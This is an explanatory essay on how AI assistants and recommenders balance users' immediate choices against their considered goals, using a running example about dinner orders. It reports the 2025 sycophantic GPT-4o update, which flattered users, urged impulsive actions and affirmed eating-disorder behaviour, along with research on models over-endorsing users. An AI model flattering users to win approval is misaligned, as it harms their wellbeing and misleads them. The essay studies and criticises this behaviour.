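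Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's judgements, without explanations. The networks reached 59 per cent in the apple study and 79 per cent in the car study. Conversation did better than choices alone in one study and worse in the other, though it needed only four to six examples.

The gain from reflection is hard to interpret because people gave the judgements used in the test after the conversation. Several said that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The full system read those suggestions in the transcript, but the simpler version had no access to them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the system moving people towards views it had already recorded. Asking them again a week later, without the model, would show whether the new views lasted.

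People can have good reasons to change their minds. If the model asks Marta whether she has thought about sugar, she may realise that her doctor's advice covered it, or she may pick up a needless worry. Her answer would look the same in the transcript either way. The conversations averaged 16 to 18 minutes and gave people little new information about the world. They are better evidence of a reflective goal than a ticked box, but they still fall short of informed and unhurried thought.

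### Using both kinds of evidence

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues share Ekstrand and Willemsen's objection to relying on behaviour, and give the example of Netflix users who save highbrow films to a list and then watch something else. But they reject replacing behaviour with self-report. People know the result of an intuitive judgement, such as that one plate of nachos is better than another, but often cannot say how they reached it. An app that relied only on Marta's explanations would miss much of what makes her enjoy a dish, just as the lottery players' instructions left out much of what drove their choices.

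They recommend combining the two and looking at behaviour over longer periods. In one experiment they cite, researchers paid Facebook users to close their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards these users spent 22 per cent less time on the site than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. With Marta's permission, a recipe app could similarly leave out desserts for a month and then see whether she went back to them.

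A simulation of film choices in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) also supports combining choices with stated aims. A recommender that modelled both a film's lasting value and its power to tempt gave simulated viewers more lasting value than one based on clicks or one based on ratings. The simulation assumes that researchers can separate value from temptation, which is difficult with real people.

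Morewedge and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of evidence to find where they disagree, but they do not say how much each should count when they do. For most dishes, Marta's clicks and her wish for less saturated fat would lead to the same recommendation. The app could ask her only about the few exceptions, such as the cheesecake, and she might be willing to answer so few questions.

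## How AI assistants choose which preferences to serve

Suppose Marta now uses an AI assistant to plan and buy her dinners. The assistant can ask her about the few dishes where her clicks conflict with her aim, and it can place the order. It has four kinds of evidence about what she wants.

The first kind of preference dates from before Marta opened the app. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write responses to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A thumbs-up usually records an immediate reaction, and most come from users other than Marta.

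The other three kinds of evidence come from her. The assistant's memory holds her past orders and conversations, which are mostly revealed choices. Her standing instructions, such as "keep my dinners light", are preferences she stated in advance. Her request tonight is an immediate choice. The lottery experiment compared past choices with written instructions as guides to later choices, but an assistant must act on all of this evidence at once.

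Unlike a recipe list, an AI assistant can ask Marta what she meant, remember her answer, and explain why it put a dish first. But it can also tailor an argument to her, and many people will find a fluent paragraph harder to discount than a photograph. If it orders soup for her, she may never learn what else it considered, whereas on a recipe site she can still scroll down to the cheesecake ranked tenth.

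### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

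An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user says she plans to live on juice for a month. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the frank reply totals 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the enthusiastic one 0.7 + 0.2*w*. The enthusiastic reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.25, so a modest change in the weights can favor flattery without anyone deciding that flattery is good.

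OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company decided to release the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

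*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange reported by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated this. ChatGPT supplied them, and someone who really had an eating disorder might have given the answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is consistent with momentary approval having overridden what users wanted later. But OpenAI published no ratings from the same people during the test and after the release, so those who liked the update and those who complained may have been different people, as may also have been the case with Google's cupcakes.

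Measuring users' long-term satisfaction may not reveal whether an AI assistant is flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Asking users a month later how the conflict ended would be a better check than counting return visits.

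Excessive flattery remained a problem after GPT-4o. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 chat model for users on its free and cheapest plans, partly to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of the gap between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such gaps occur because training can lag behind the document or contradict it, and never covers every situation. The rules are therefore evidence of what a company intends and are useful for comparing companies' aims.

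OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the passage closest to Marta's problem, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. A model that aims for immediate approval fails people in the cases they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. The model may raise these points, but it must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

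This resembles the distinction between a reflective goal and the evidence for one. If Marta's assistant suspects that she will regret the pizza, OpenAI would let it say so, but that suspicion would not entitle it to order soup instead.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to look beyond the immediate request to the user's deeper aims, while respecting the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

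| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term wellbeing | Raise what the user might think on reflection | Give weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests |
| Engagement | Optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that does not benefit them | Be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user is |
| Reliance | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Support reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |
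| Autonomy | Help people understand, choose and act for themselves | Lean towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user |
| Paternalism | Do not substitute the model's judgement for the user's | Treat paternalism and moralising as disrespectful |

Despite their different styles, Anthropic and OpenAI both reject engagement as a goal in itself, and both would let Marta have her pizza. Anthropic gives wellbeing a more direct role by asking Claude to weigh a person's flourishing when deciding how to help. OpenAI puts more emphasis on telling the person about a concern and then leaving the decision to them. Claude might therefore be somewhat more likely to raise Marta's long-term aims unprompted, though only a test of both companies' models could confirm this.

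OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. An assistant that lectured a user while helping them order pizza would be making a similar mistake.

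Someone still has to judge what counts as "user benefit." Both companies refer to what people would endorse or decide on reflection, but a model has access only to messages and stored memories.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section of the Spec on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of a person's preferences. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The model could thus use a history of pizza orders to interpret "the usual", but should not order pizza when the user asks for soup.

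The Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists OpenAI's fixed rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines. This ranking alone cannot settle Marta's conflict, because she gave both the January instruction and tonight's request. It matters more if a delivery company builds the assistant, because its developer instructions rank above hers.

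### Agents that shop and assistants that advise on health

Personal agents have made this conflict a practical matter. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the company had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that the company's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks.

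An agent that shops for someone can distort the record it learns from. Suppose Marta had pizza on six of her last ten Fridays, and the agent now orders her most frequent Friday dinner without asking. After ten more Fridays, pizza's share of the record has risen from 60 to 80 per cent (16 of 20). Her taste may not have changed, because she may have eaten what arrived only to avoid the trouble of sending it back. Designers can limit the problem by marking which orders she chose and which the agent chose, and by having the agent learn mainly from hers.

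OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. According to its release notes, a model should act only within limits it has agreed with the user, as a consultant works under a contract, and should prefer steps that the user can reverse. For example, a user has time to correct an order of groceries for next week, but not an order for a hot pizza. The October 2026 revision lets users override the rule on side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change but notes that, according to an AI model, it changes little in practice.

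Health assistants add expert knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models for developers, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Releasebot reproduces the company's warning that the models do not replace professional judgement. Such a system could explain to Marta how saturated fat affects cholesterol far more reliably than a recipe site could, but the medical evidence would not show how much pleasure she is willing to give up for a lower reading.

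### Counselling people who are undecided about their diet

An assistant could also help a person think through the conflict. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) built CounselLLM, a system for people who know they eat badly but have not decided to change. They based it on Llama 3 8B, the same small model that Li and colleagues used in their nutrition chatbot.

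The system follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people with mixed feelings about a change. The counsellor asks open questions, affirms the client's strengths, reflects what the client has said and summarises. Bak and colleagues gave the model a counsellor's persona, background on diet and behaviour change, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. They did not retrain it.

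The first test compared five versions of the system on 27 written scenarios, such as a person who wants a better breakfast but has no time to prepare one. The full version prompted people to think about the benefits of eating well 1.52 times per reply, against 0.52 for the unmodified model. It mentioned the downsides of eating badly 0.52 times per reply, against 0.07. Two human counsellors answered the same scenarios. CounselLLM asked open questions and reflected people's words back to them about as often as the counsellors did, but it offered more affirmations and talked more about the downsides of bad habits.

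The second experiment had 26 participants who intended to adopt a healthy diet within six months, but not within 30 days. They talked with CounselLLM and the unmodified model for about ten minutes each, in varying order. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to make an immediate change.

Their intentions rose after both conversations, and clearly more after CounselLLM (p < 0.001). Their knowledge and their views of the risks and benefits did not measurably change. Bak and colleagues suggest that these people already knew the facts, and that thinking about the sort of person they wanted to be strengthened their intentions. In the last third of the conversations, CounselLLM's users made 19 statements committing to change and none resisting it, while users of the unmodified model made 20 statements resisting change.

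One participant felt uncomfortable when CounselLLM asked how a sugar habit fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, but said the question made them take the habit more seriously. A flattering assistant would probably not have asked it. CounselLLM also offered 50 affirmations in the last third of the conversations, compared with 12 from the unmodified model. Encouragement can help people act on their aims, but this much could also lead them to agree because it is a pleasant way to end the chat.

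The conversations favored changing the habit over keeping it. The researchers instructed the system to encourage reflection on the harm done by unhealthy habits, and they measured success by the intention to change. A participant who thought carefully and concluded that her diet was worth its risks would have counted as a failure. Favoring change is easier to defend for these participants, who had said they meant to change eventually, than for someone like Sugden's Jane, who is content with her cake.

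Participants shared their screens with the researchers during the conversations and rated their intentions right after, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. The researchers did not record what participants ate, and in Li and colleagues' seven-week trial, a counselling feature did not clearly improve diet. To test more fairly whether an assistant helps people settle a conflict, researchers could ask them a month later what they had decided, whether they still agreed with it and whether they had felt pushed. They would count a settled decision to leave the diet alone as a possible success.

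A public version would also need to screen users for eating disorders. The study's listed exclusions covered language and internet access but not these disorders, and the Tessa case showed that ordinary weight-loss advice can harm people who have them.

### The usual pizza on a hard Friday

In January, Marta told her agent to keep her dinners light. In March, after a bad day at work, she tells it to order the usual pizza. The agent could follow any of five policies.

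| Policy | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow history | Orders the pizza, as on most Fridays | It would do the same on a Friday when she wanted soup |
| Follow the latest request | Orders the pizza | Her January instruction never has any effect when it matters |
| Follow the standing goal | Orders a light dinner instead | She gets food she did not ask for, and may buy the pizza anyway |
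| Ask once | Mentions the January instruction, then orders whatever she says | The question becomes tiresome if it comes every week |
| Apply her advance rule | Orders the first two pizzas of a month and offers a lighter dish before the third | The rule covers only what she foresaw |

The first two policies lead to the same pizza order for different reasons, so we can't tell from tonight's order which one the agent follows. The third policy makes Marta's January instruction stricter than she did. "Keep my dinners light" could mean every dinner or most of them, and few people who say it want the agent to refuse a direct request.

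Asking Marta a question is worthwhile, roughly, if *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a reminder would lead her to choose the lighter dinner and be glad of it, *L* is how much better off she would then be, and *c* is how much the question would annoy her. The figures below are invented, on a scale she chose.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *pL* | *c* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
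| First such Friday | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fourth, after three identical answers | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Medical diet | 0.10 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Signs of an eating disorder | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 50 | No |

An agent that remembers Marta's answers can therefore stop asking. But its estimate of *p* depends on how it interprets her, and a company could set *c* low to justify nagging her or high to justify selling her more pizza. Marta should be able to see and change how often the agent plans to ask.

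Now suppose the goal is out of date. She wanted light dinners because she was training for a race, and the race was in February. Following the goal is now a mistake, and counting pizzas under her advance rule serves no purpose. It is worth asking whether she still wants light dinners, even if she will certainly have the pizza tonight, because her answer would improve every later dinner. An agent could also ask for an end date when she first gives the instruction.

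Ignoring a diet can do more harm when the diet is medical. If Marta has heart failure and orders a pizza after her doctor has told her to limit salt, she may have forgotten how salty it is, so the agent should tell her in a sentence and offer the nearest low-salt dish. If she still wants the pizza, refusing would protect her only until she opened another app, and it might teach her to hide her meals from the agent. The agent also shouldn't assume that the doctor's advice is her own goal. She may have accepted it fully, or with an exception for Fridays. It is best for the agent to ask her, when she enters the diet, what to do if she orders something outside it.

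Signs of an eating disorder are a reason to stop following a standing goal to eat lighter. Suppose Marta's "light" dinners have shrunk since January, she has begun to cancel meals, and tonight she asks for pizza, her first full dinner in weeks. Substituting soup would reinforce the disorder, and even a friendly reminder of her January goal could do harm. The agent should order the pizza without comment and stop promoting lighter food. Always following her latest request would also be unsafe, because she might ask tomorrow for help skipping dinner. The rule she set in advance is no safer, because the disorder may have shaped it.

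The agent could easily misread the signs. Marta may eat her main meal at work, or someone else may be cooking. For another person, a large pizza order might be part of a pattern of bingeing, though scolding would hardly help then either. An agent that sees only orders should not diagnose anyone. It can stop pushing a diet, since stopping would do a healthy user little harm, and it can ask in a separate conversation how eating has been going and suggest a doctor or an eating-disorder service.

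On an ordinary Friday, the assistant does best to ask Marta once and then obey her answer, unless she has written a rule. A rule lets her decide in advance how much her January decisions may restrain her in March. But in the grocery experiment, customers who had exchanged their food were less likely to accept commitment, so the people who would gain most from a rule may never write one.

### Requests, goals and roles

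People who favour deference to the present request would have the agent order the pizza, because Marta knows how her day went and the agent does not. Her January instruction was a general remark, perhaps a New Year's resolution, while tonight's request is specific and recent. Deference is also easy to check, since she can see whether she got what she asked for, whereas nobody can check an agent's claim to have served her deeper self. Sugden's defence of opportunity also supports ordering the pizza, since an agent that withholds it narrows her options for her own good.

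Deferring to a person's latest request works poorly for instructions that people give because they expect to waver. Marta would have had little reason to tell her agent in January to keep dinners light if she meant this to apply only on evenings when she already wanted salad. That instruction was also a request, and it was about evenings like this one. If the agent always followed her latest request, she could not get its help in keeping a resolution, even if she explicitly asked for it.

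Supporters of serving considered goals can cite the readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, who felt better off with articles they would ideally read, and the grocery customers who chose commitment again after trying it. An assistant also has a better chance than a recipe site of learning what someone thinks after reflection, because it can discuss the question and return to it months later. But the assistant's questions help form the answer, as in Blair and colleagues' study, so a company with strong views on diet could lead millions of people to the same considered goal through its assistant.

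Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a third view, rejecting the choice between two sets of preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that preferences are a poor foundation for deciding how AI should behave. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and people may hold values that can't be compared on a common scale. Like Infante and colleagues, they doubt that a rational person must have a complete ranking for an assistant to discover. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should be able to negotiate and agree on those norms.

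In Marta's case, the answer would then depend on the job she has given the agent. A waiter brings the pizza without mentioning her diet. A dietitian brings up the diet and asks what happened. A personal assistant might remind her once, since keeping track of an employer's plans is part of the job, and would then place the order. None of them needs to work out which of her preferences reflects what she really wants. Their norms also cover things her preferences don't, such as not sharing her health records with the restaurant and refusing a commission for steering her order.

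OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. Its new Spec includes relevant social and professional norms under the value of care, according to Newsroom America, but the Spec is still based on faithfulness to what people intend.

Giving an AI assistant a role solves only part of the problem. People have had centuries to work out what they expect of waiters and doctors, but an agent that reads Marta's email, knows her cholesterol and orders her dinner combines several jobs with different norms. At present, the companies mostly decide which norms apply when it orders on Friday night. A good personal assistant also has to know what the employer wants, so even with a clear role, the agent still has to work out which of Marta's preferences to serve. Marta could settle part of this herself by telling the agent, when she connects it to the pizzeria, whether to act as a waiter or a dietitian.
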